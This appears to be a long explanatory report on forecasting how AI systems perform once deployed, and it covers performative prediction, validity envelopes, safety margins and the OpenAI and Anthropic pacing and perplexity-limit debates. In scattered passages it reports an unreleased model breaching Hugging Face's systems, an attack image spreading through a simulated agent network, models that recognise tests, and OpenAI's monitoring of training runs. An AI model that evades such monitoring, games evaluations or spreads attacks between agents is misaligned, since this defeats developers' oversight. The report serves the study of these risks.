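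Systems from different suppliers may share errors too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because the best models are so expensive to train. They add that the training data of different models overlap heavily. Suppose the hospital's checking model misses 2% of doctors' errors, but 40% of the errors made by a drafting model built on the same underlying model. Once the drafting model replaces the doctors' typing, the share of errors that gets past the check rises twentyfold. The hospital could discover this by testing the two models together, but only after both exist. Hammond and colleagues recommend using more varied models, releasing updates gradually and monitoring for correlated behaviour.

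Errors can also build up as information passes between systems. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, for example for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, it answered ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each step lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models probably lose much less. But even a model that lost only 1% per step would lose about 8% over eight steps.

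Groups of agents can develop habits that are hard to predict from a single agent's behavior. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which copies of one model repeatedly played a game that rewards selfishness in the short run and cooperation in the long run. Later generations could inherit strategies that had worked. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, groups of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini models often stayed below 60%. The study used five random starts per model, and all three models are out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The decline in the GPT-4 groups is more relevant here, because a test of only the first generation would have missed it.

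Attacks can also spread through a network. Gu and colleagues, whose work the same report discusses, showed that one manipulated image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent passes the attack to one new agent per round, the attack reaches a million agents in 20 rounds. Forecasting the damage requires knowing which agents exchange data with each other, as well as how easily one agent can be fooled.

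The best-known real case, the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, predates language models. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. Later studies concluded that these programs made the crash worse but did not start it.

### Institutions change their rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, "or perhaps many more" without new policies. The committee adopted new policies, and STOC's public list now has 1,665 papers.

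The STOC committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problems. It worried about the number and quality of papers, and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Everyone may use AI, but authors must disclose substantive use. AI had a much smaller role in the previous edition, when STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors optional feedback from a Gemini-based tool before they submitted.

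A paper is valuable to its author partly as evidence of ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many other people can produce one. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had correctly predicted that AI would write proofs good enough for STOC by 2026. She could still have been wrong to conclude that researchers with AI would have better careers because they would have more papers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five applicants for a job is an outstanding researcher. Before capable AI, 60% of outstanding applicants and 5% of the others have a paper good enough for STOC, so an applicant with such a paper has a 75% chance of being outstanding. With AI, the shares rise to 90% and 60%, and the chance falls to 27%. The paper is now much weaker evidence that the applicant is outstanding, even though papers may be as correct as before and a new algorithm is just as useful whoever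 found it.

The rules then changed what counts as a good submission. Under STOC's instructions for the videos, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An AI system can therefore write a perfect paper and still have it rejected. A forecaster who used acceptance at STOC as her validity indicator would have needed to predict both AI progress and a committee's vote.

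Hiring may change in similar ways. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, argues that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes junior researchers who don't know how committees will value proofs that applicants did not devise themselves. Huiberts recommends judging each applicant on three chosen papers, as committees in Europe already commonly do. A fourth paper would then add almost nothing to an application, however easily AI could produce it.

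Even the direction of the response can be hard to guess. The FAccT conference, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 edition. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may use it for the 2027 edition if they disclose it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

STOC's committee predicted a surge in submissions and adopted rules partly to limit it. The final count is a poor test of the forecast because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived under the old rules. Researchers call a forecast performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

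A forecast can also work against itself. Suppose 10% of dangerous doses reach patients if nobody issues a warning. Each percentage point in a published forecast makes the hospital's staff careful enough to lower the failure rate by half a point. If the forecast is f percent, the failure rate in percent is

10 − 0.5f

Forecasting a 10% failure rate leads to an actual rate of 5%, so the forecast looks badly wrong. If the forecaster corrects it to 5%, staff relax and the rate rises to 7.5%. The only forecast that comes true is 6.7%, the solution of f = 10 − 0.5f. If she keeps publishing the latest observed rate, her forecasts go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.9 and so on, approaching 6.7%.

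The forecasts settle because staff respond fairly weakly to them. If each point in the forecast lowered failures by 1.5 points, the self-consistent forecast would be 4%, but a forecaster who started at 5% would next publish 2.5%, then 6.25%, then 0.6%, then 9.1%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that a model its developers keep refitting to the latest data converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, and otherwise may never settle. In their extreme example, an event always happens when the forecast is below 50% and never happens when it is above, so the forecasts jump between 1 and 0 forever.

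Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this reason. But in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently even when there are jumps, by letting the forecaster randomise. In the extreme example, a forecaster who switches at random between 49% and 51% sees the event happen half the time, so her forecasts are right on average.

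But such a forecast can be useless. Perdomo proves that it can be perfectly calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an exaggerated version of the bank example, borrowers default exactly as often as the bank predicts, because of the interest it charges. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone, half of them default and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. If it predicts 0%, nobody defaults and the score is 0, the best possible.

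Performative effects also weaken the guarantee of proper scoring rules that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. In one of the coin examples from the 2020 paper, with numbers filled in, the chance of success is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The honest, self-consistent forecast is 75%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is too high, since it raises the true chance to only 76.7%, but it has a lower and therefore better expected score of 0.1833. It scores better because it makes the outcome more certain, and so easier to predict.

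The goal of a forecast may be to change the outcome rather than to be accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. At the hospital, the inaccurate forecast of 10% leads to fewer failures than the accurate one of 6.7%. The inflated forecast would probably stop working once staff noticed that the forecasts were always too high. Zhou and colleagues list such causal loops among the open theoretical questions about predicting AI.

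### What the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law add

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised his colleagues for using relationships in past data to predict the effects of a new policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, was that people's behaviour in those data was a response to the old policy and would change under the new one. At the hospital, pharmacists who check every prescription by hand may catch 60% of the model's errors. If the hospital uses that figure to predict what happens when pharmacists see only flagged cases, it assumes that their habits will stay the same. The prediction can fail even if it is never published. Lucas's remedy was to model the causes of the habits, which here would be the pharmacists' time, their incentives and how often a closer look turns up a mistake.

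Goodhart's law is about measures that people use as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relation tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Suppose a hospital's prescriptions include 100 dangerous doses, 70 obvious and 30 subtle. A model flags all of them and raises 100 false alarms, so pharmacists accept half of its warnings. The hospital then starts paying the model's supplier according to the share of warnings accepted. The supplier adjusts the model so that it flags only the 70 obvious cases and raises five false alarms. The share of accepted warnings rises to 93%, but the model no longer flags the 30 subtle dangerous doses.

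The STOC case also involves Goodhart's law, because many universities counted papers as a measure of research ability and AI has made it much easier to raise the count. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. The hospital staff in the example above became more careful because they read a warning, not because they were trying to improve anyone's score. The difference matters to a forecaster because the hospital can keep a measure secret or replace it if a supplier is gaming it, but if staff are reacting to a forecast, the hospital has to find out how strongly they react.

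### What can still be forecast

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial. The hospital could measure the strength of the reaction to a forecast by showing different wards different forecasts and comparing their failure rates. If wards shown a forecast of 10% had a failure rate of 5%, and wards shown 5% had a rate of 7.5%, those results would be enough to recover the line 10 − 0.5f. If every ward saw the same forecast, the hospital could not separate the effect of the warning from everything else that happened that year.

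Some relations are likely to survive a change in setting because they depend on physical limits or arithmetic instead of habit. If a pharmacist needs four minutes to investigate a warning, she can't investigate more than 120 in eight hours under any policy. STOC's committee has 99 members, so if three read each paper, an increase from 800 to 1,665 submissions raises the load per member from 24 papers to 50. From this, a forecaster could have predicted that the committee would have to do something, though she could hardly have predicted the compulsory video.

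Bounds are also useful, because they hold even when nobody knows how closely errors are related. For ten agents that each fail 1% of the time, they are:

| Arrangement | Failure rate if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps that must all be right | 9.6% | 1% to 10% |
| Ten checkers, of which one must notice | 10⁻¹⁸ percent | 0% to 1% |

Assuming independence gave nearly the worst case for the chain but close to the best case for the checkers, so a cautious hospital would plan for 1% with the checkers. Both ranges also assume that each agent still fails 1% of the time when its input comes from other agents, and the experiment with rewritten articles is a reason to doubt that.

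The same method can bound the overall success rate when some uses are new. If 80% of future cases are of a familiar kind with 99% success and nothing is known about the rest, overall success will be between 79.2% and 99.2%. That range is too wide for a hospital to act on, but it shows how much uncertainty a pilot of the new uses could remove.

Simulations could narrow such ranges. Researchers can have thousands of artificial agents trade, negotiate or pass on messages, and can vary the size of the network or the mix of models. Hammond and colleagues regard realism as the fundamental difficulty, because a simulation must be close enough to the real world to predict it but simple enough to run and analyse. Running large populations of the most advanced models would cost too much, so they suggest training smaller models to imitate the larger ones in a limited field.

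The experiments on rewriting, cooperation and infection show what can happen among simulated agents, but none compared its results with a deployed population. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed studies of how well simulations match real deployments as work still to be done. The closest checks in the previous sections had mixed results and covered smaller systems, each with one model and its user or tools. The failure rates OpenAI estimated by replaying past conversations were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, while simulated patients in the British chatbot trial did much better than real ones. In a simulated population, small errors in each agent's simulated behavior can also amplify each other.

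Researchers could test a simulation by setting it up with data from before a past change, such as data on STOC's authors and reviewers in early 2026, and checking whether it produces anything like the surge that followed. A convincing test would have to cover several cases, including some in which little changed, because a simulation that always predicts upheaval would pass a test that included only upheavals.

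### Is frequent updating enough?

Forecasters may not need to foresee all these changes. Most institutions change slowly, and many people have yet to adopt AI, so a forecaster who updates often might never be far behind. At the success rates in the transplant-unit example, overall success falls by only 0.4 percentage points for each extra point in the share of unusual prescriptions. If that share grows by one point a month, a three-month-old forecast is off by 1.2 points. The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues also supports this view when people respond weakly to forecasts.

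STOC's forecast is also evidence for updating. The conference had received 800 submissions twice in a row, which gave no sign of growth. But the committee also looked at SODA and ITCS, two related conferences with earlier deadlines, where submissions had risen by 50% and 66%. Its upper estimate of 1,600 was only 4% too low.

Updating worked less well for ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions grew from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. Someone who expected the first growth rate to repeat would have predicted about 33,000. Changes may also come faster as AI speeds up AI research.

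The convergence proof requires that the same model always produce the same response, no matter when people use it. The STOC case violates this condition. After STOC changed its rules, an AI-written paper received a different response from the one an equally good paper would have received a year earlier. When responses change for reasons other than a forecaster's own forecasts, the theorem no longer guarantees that her forecasts will converge, even if she keeps refitting her model.

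Updating also works only when harm builds up more slowly than the updates arrive. The hospital could see a gradual shift towards unusual prescriptions in monthly figures, but those figures would not help if a faulty update spread from the drafting model to the checking model in one afternoon. And the hospital has to commit before it has any results from the 2028 model to update on.

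## Acting on forecasts that may be wrong

The hospital has to commit early, but it can choose a plan that works across a range of outcomes. For instance, it could keep enough pharmacists to check every prescription by hand for the first six months, or let the model handle only the kinds of prescription on which it has proved reliable. Either choice will waste some money if the model is excellent, but the hospital can make either one without knowing in 2026 how good the model will be.

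### Where a system works well enough

A validity envelope is the part of an ecosystem in which a system works well and people can tell beforehand that it will. Zhou and colleagues define it by two conditions. If E′ is the envelope, then

𝕍(p̂, E′) ≥ ω and 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ] ≤ σ

Within E′, the forecaster expects outcomes that are on average at least as good as ω, and her forecasts are off by at most σ on average.

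The car succeeds on 95% of straight roads and 30% of winding ones. If the minimum success rate ω is 90% and the maximum Brier score σ is 0.05, straight roads meet both limits, with a Brier score of 0.0475. All roads together meet neither, with 62.5% success and a score of 0.129. A car with a 62.5% chance of success on every road has no envelope at these limits, because no group of roads meets them.

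Each condition excludes a case that the other would allow. A system that always fails is fully predictable, so it satisfies any σ, but it can't reach a positive ω. Because the forecaster calculates expected validity from her own probabilities, she could meet any ω by giving every case a 100% chance of success, but her errors would then exceed σ.

A buyer may have to choose between a higher average success rate and more predictable failures. For example, model X succeeds on every adult's prescription and fails on every child's, and children make up 20% of patients. Model Y succeeds on 90% of prescriptions, and its failures follow no visible pattern. The pharmacists have time to check 200 prescriptions out of every 1,000. With X, they check the children's prescriptions, which leaves no failures among the rest. With Y, they can only check 200 at random, which leaves about 80 failures among the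 other 800. If the pharmacists had no time to check prescriptions, Y would be better, with 100 failures against 200.

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. The example supports them only where someone can take over the cases the system can't handle and can recognise them in time. They warn that a driver who is supposed to take the wheel in difficult conditions but can't tell when they are coming may even make things worse.

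### Refusing doubtful cases

The simplest way to stay inside an envelope is a rejection rule, under which the system handles a case only if the forecast chance of success is at least τ. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the success rate among accepted cases will be at least τ.

Zhou and colleagues report an early test on GPT-3. Refusing every case in which an assessor put the chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. For a model that was right half the time, this would raise the success rate on the remaining cases from 50% to 65%. GPT-3 evidently attempted many tasks on which it had almost no chance of success, and the assessor could identify them.

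The best threshold depends on what a failure costs. If a pharmacist's check costs r and a missed error costs c, a check is worth it when (1 − p)c is greater than r, so

τ = 1 − r/c

A threshold τ of 1% makes sense only if a failure is hardly worse than a check. If a missed dose is 1,000 times as bad as a check, τ is 99.9%. An assessor would then have to distinguish a 99.95% chance from a 99.8% chance, and current assessors are far less precise than that. The forecasts in the ADeLe trials were off by an average of 3.7 points on new benchmarks.

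*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of prediction. It scores a language model and an assessor as a pair, on both performance and predictability. It includes the models' results on individual questions from popular datasets, along with some baseline assessors. Researchers can test a pair on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, and can improve its score with a better assessor or a more predictable model.

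Scoring each model together with its assessor can reverse a ranking based on accuracy alone. One model might get 85% of questions right, with an assessor that can't tell which. A weaker model might get only 80% right, but have an assessor that can pick out 70% of the questions as ones the model will answer with 95% accuracy. A buyer who needs 95% accuracy could use the weaker model for those questions but couldn't use the stronger model at all. The hospital could use such a ranking in 2028 to choose between finished models.

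### Training a model to fail predictably

The extreme-value method extends a line through a model's riskiest test results, so it can miss a rare kind of query that the tests don't include. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common queries can do better, so they change the model rather than the forecasting method.

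The training procedure repeatedly splits a large collection of inputs at random into a small set representing the tests and a large set representing deployment. It fits the line to the riskiest results in the small set, measures how far the line misses the riskiest results in the large one, and adjusts the model to reduce that error. A model could also improve the forecast by becoming riskier until its failures lay on the line. To discourage this, the procedure uses the error on an input only when correcting it would lower the risk.

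In the password game, where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training directly against the risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under direct training.

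Other results were weaker. In a simulated grid with hidden dangers, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the researchers just trained the agent to do well. On real toxic prompts, they used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. The median improvement there was a factor of 3.3, so typical errors shrank by slightly less than half.

The largest language models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the best results come from an artificial game. Training also cannot remove the part of the error that comes from which inputs happen to be in the test set. Finally, someone has to supply the rare cases. If no one thinks to include prescriptions with the weight in pounds, nothing in the training directly makes the model's mistakes on them predictable.

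### How large a safety margin has to be

Developers' own safety rules mostly use thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

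How far is far enough? A developer that tests its models at intervals wants to be fairly sure that they won't cross the threshold before the next test. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a 95% chance of staying below it requires a margin of

m = gΔ + 1.645 × √(e² + (sΔ)²)

Here g is the expected growth in capability per year, Δ is the time between tests in years, e is the standard error of a test, and s is the standard error of the growth forecast. The illustration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, with growth of 14 points a year. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 and a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so e is about 1 point. The right-hand column uses an assumed s of 7 points a year.

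| Time between tests | Expected growth | Margin if the growth rate is certain | Margin if it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 5.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 8.6 points | 13.0 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 15.6 points | 25.6 points |

With yearly tests, uncertainty about growth adds 10 points to the margin, and the developer would have to stop about 22 months before it expected to reach the threshold. With monthly tests, the same uncertainty adds only 0.3 points, and the developer could continue until less than three months before that point. If growth unexpectedly doubled to 28 points a year, only the monthly margin would still be larger than the growth between tests.

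Frequent testing is a good substitute for a long-range forecast, and developers have reason to automate it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up with the changes.

But tests don't help with preparations that take a long time. If new safeguards take six months to build and tests are a month apart, the developer has to look seven months ahead, and the margin for starting work rises from 3.1 to 15.1 points. The formula also assumes steady growth. On AISI's hardest network, one OpenAI model never succeeded and a later one succeeded in every completed run, so no margin on that score would have given a warning.

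### When release is too late

A threshold for release does not protect against harm during development. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days.

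OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs, and extended its monitoring of training runs and tests in which models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. When an alert is of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

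Monitoring of this kind depends much less on forecasts, because it reacts to what a model does. The smaller runs still require OpenAI to forecast that good behaviour in a small run will carry over to a large one. That is a weaker assumption than a two-year trend, but GPT-6.1 Astra shows that behaviour can change even between closely related models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that were once hypothetical.

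Anthropic also changed its rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

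In the same policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe. This avoids committing to tests that may be obsolete in a year, but it is harder to enforce, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

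Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, capabilities advance twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. By its definition, if models normally gain the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in compute in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase, or two normal years of progress in one. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The baselines may not match exactly, but even if they do, the range is too wide to show whether Anthropic meets this condition.

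Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release can replace one forecast about all future uses with a series of forecasts, each covering only the next stage. Suppose the hospital starts with 300 prescriptions, has pharmacists check every result, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The hospital should then expect at most 30 failures if the next stage has 3,000 prescriptions, or at most 6 if it has 600.

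These limits depend only on how much larger each stage is than the one before, so the hospital doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance. Smaller increases take longer. The hospital would pass 100,000 prescriptions in three steps if it grew tenfold each time, but would need nine if it doubled. The calculation holds only if each stage has the same mix of cases as the last and failures come to light before the next stage begins. A slow decline in pharmacists' skills, for example, would go unnoticed.

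Developers can also stage access by user. Anthropic's policy includes access controls that exempt trusted users from some of its filters. After release, the company keeps looking for ways around its safeguards, partly by paying outsiders who find them.

### Should developers limit perplexity?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply well before an AI system's release. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman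 added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a system to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. The equivalence is exact because a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A model with a perplexity of 4 therefore needs two bits per token, and one with a perplexity of 2 needs one. If this process is the main source of AI's abilities, progress in compression is the key yardstick for progress in AI.

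Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. As a start, he published OpenAI's own figures. These help competitors see where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them.

Loss is also the easiest part of the chain to forecast, which is an advantage for a limit. A developer would usually know before training whether a model would break a limit on loss, but wouldn't know this for a limit on hacking skill.

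*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is far removed from tests that a developer could use to decide what to do, does not capture progress made after the initial training, and has an unknown minimum.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out with his figures.

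His main objection is that loss does not reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

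Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. In a crude version of this trick, the model cuts the probability of every likely token by 10% and spreads the remainder over nonsense, which raises its loss by about 0.1. Anyone who knows the trick can reverse it. Larsen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some real text, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

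Kaplan expects that limiting only the initial training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures could be used together with Anthropic's waiting period. He also doesn't want to rely on compute alone, although he thinks it may still be the most important resource in AI development. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training.

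In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on the Epoch index to its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, with an interval for the remaining pace of 35% to 75% of the present rate. But the estimate comes from a period without limits. Companies under a limit would move effort into later training, so the remaining pace could well be higher.

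OpenAI's perplexity curve suggests that how much a limit would slow progress also changes over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. Perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have slowed OpenAI little until late 2025 but a great deal in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to measure on.

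The two companies disagree less than it seems from the exchange, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone and Kaplan doesn't reject it. Larsen and colleagues similarly think that a simple ban on lower perplexity for the next few months would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. The remaining choice is between perplexity, which developers can predict before training, and measures that are more closely related to the danger. Kaplan's measures would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but developers can take them only once the model exists, and a model that recognises tests may distort the results.

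### What a checkable forecast has to state

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. This forecast is too vague to check, because "could" fits any probability above zero and people will disagree about what counts as a burst.

The hospital could demand more from its supplier. This is one forecast about the 2028 model that someone could check, with invented figures:

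| Element | What the forecast states | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version the hospital uses, with its normal settings | The supplier reports results for a stronger version |
| Setting | All wards, with pharmacists seeing only flagged cases | Easy wards make the model look safe |
| Indicator | Fewer than 5 dangerous doses reach patients per 10,000 prescriptions, by a blind review of all records | People argue afterwards about what was dangerous |
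| Date | January to March 2029 | The forecast can always come true later |
| Probability | 70% | Any outcome fits |
| Scoring rule | Brier score, compared with a forecast of no change from 2026 | The forecaster picks a flattering measure |

The forecast should also say what happens if the model arrives late, for example that the forecast is cancelled or counted as a failure. It should state whether staff will see the forecast, since they may behave differently if they do. A forecast is more useful if it gives probabilities for several thresholds. The supplier might give a 30% chance of fewer than 2 dangerous doses, 70% of fewer than 5 and 95% of fewer than 20. If the result is 8, the three squared errors are 0.09, 0.49 and 0.0025, which average 0.19.

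A single result can't show whether a 70% forecast was sound, because such forecasts should fail three times in ten. Out of 20 independent forecasts at 70%, about 14 should come true, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see ten or fewer come true only about 5% of the time. The hospital could ask for such forecasts before each model the supplier releases between now and 2028, and use the record to decide how many pharmacists to keep.
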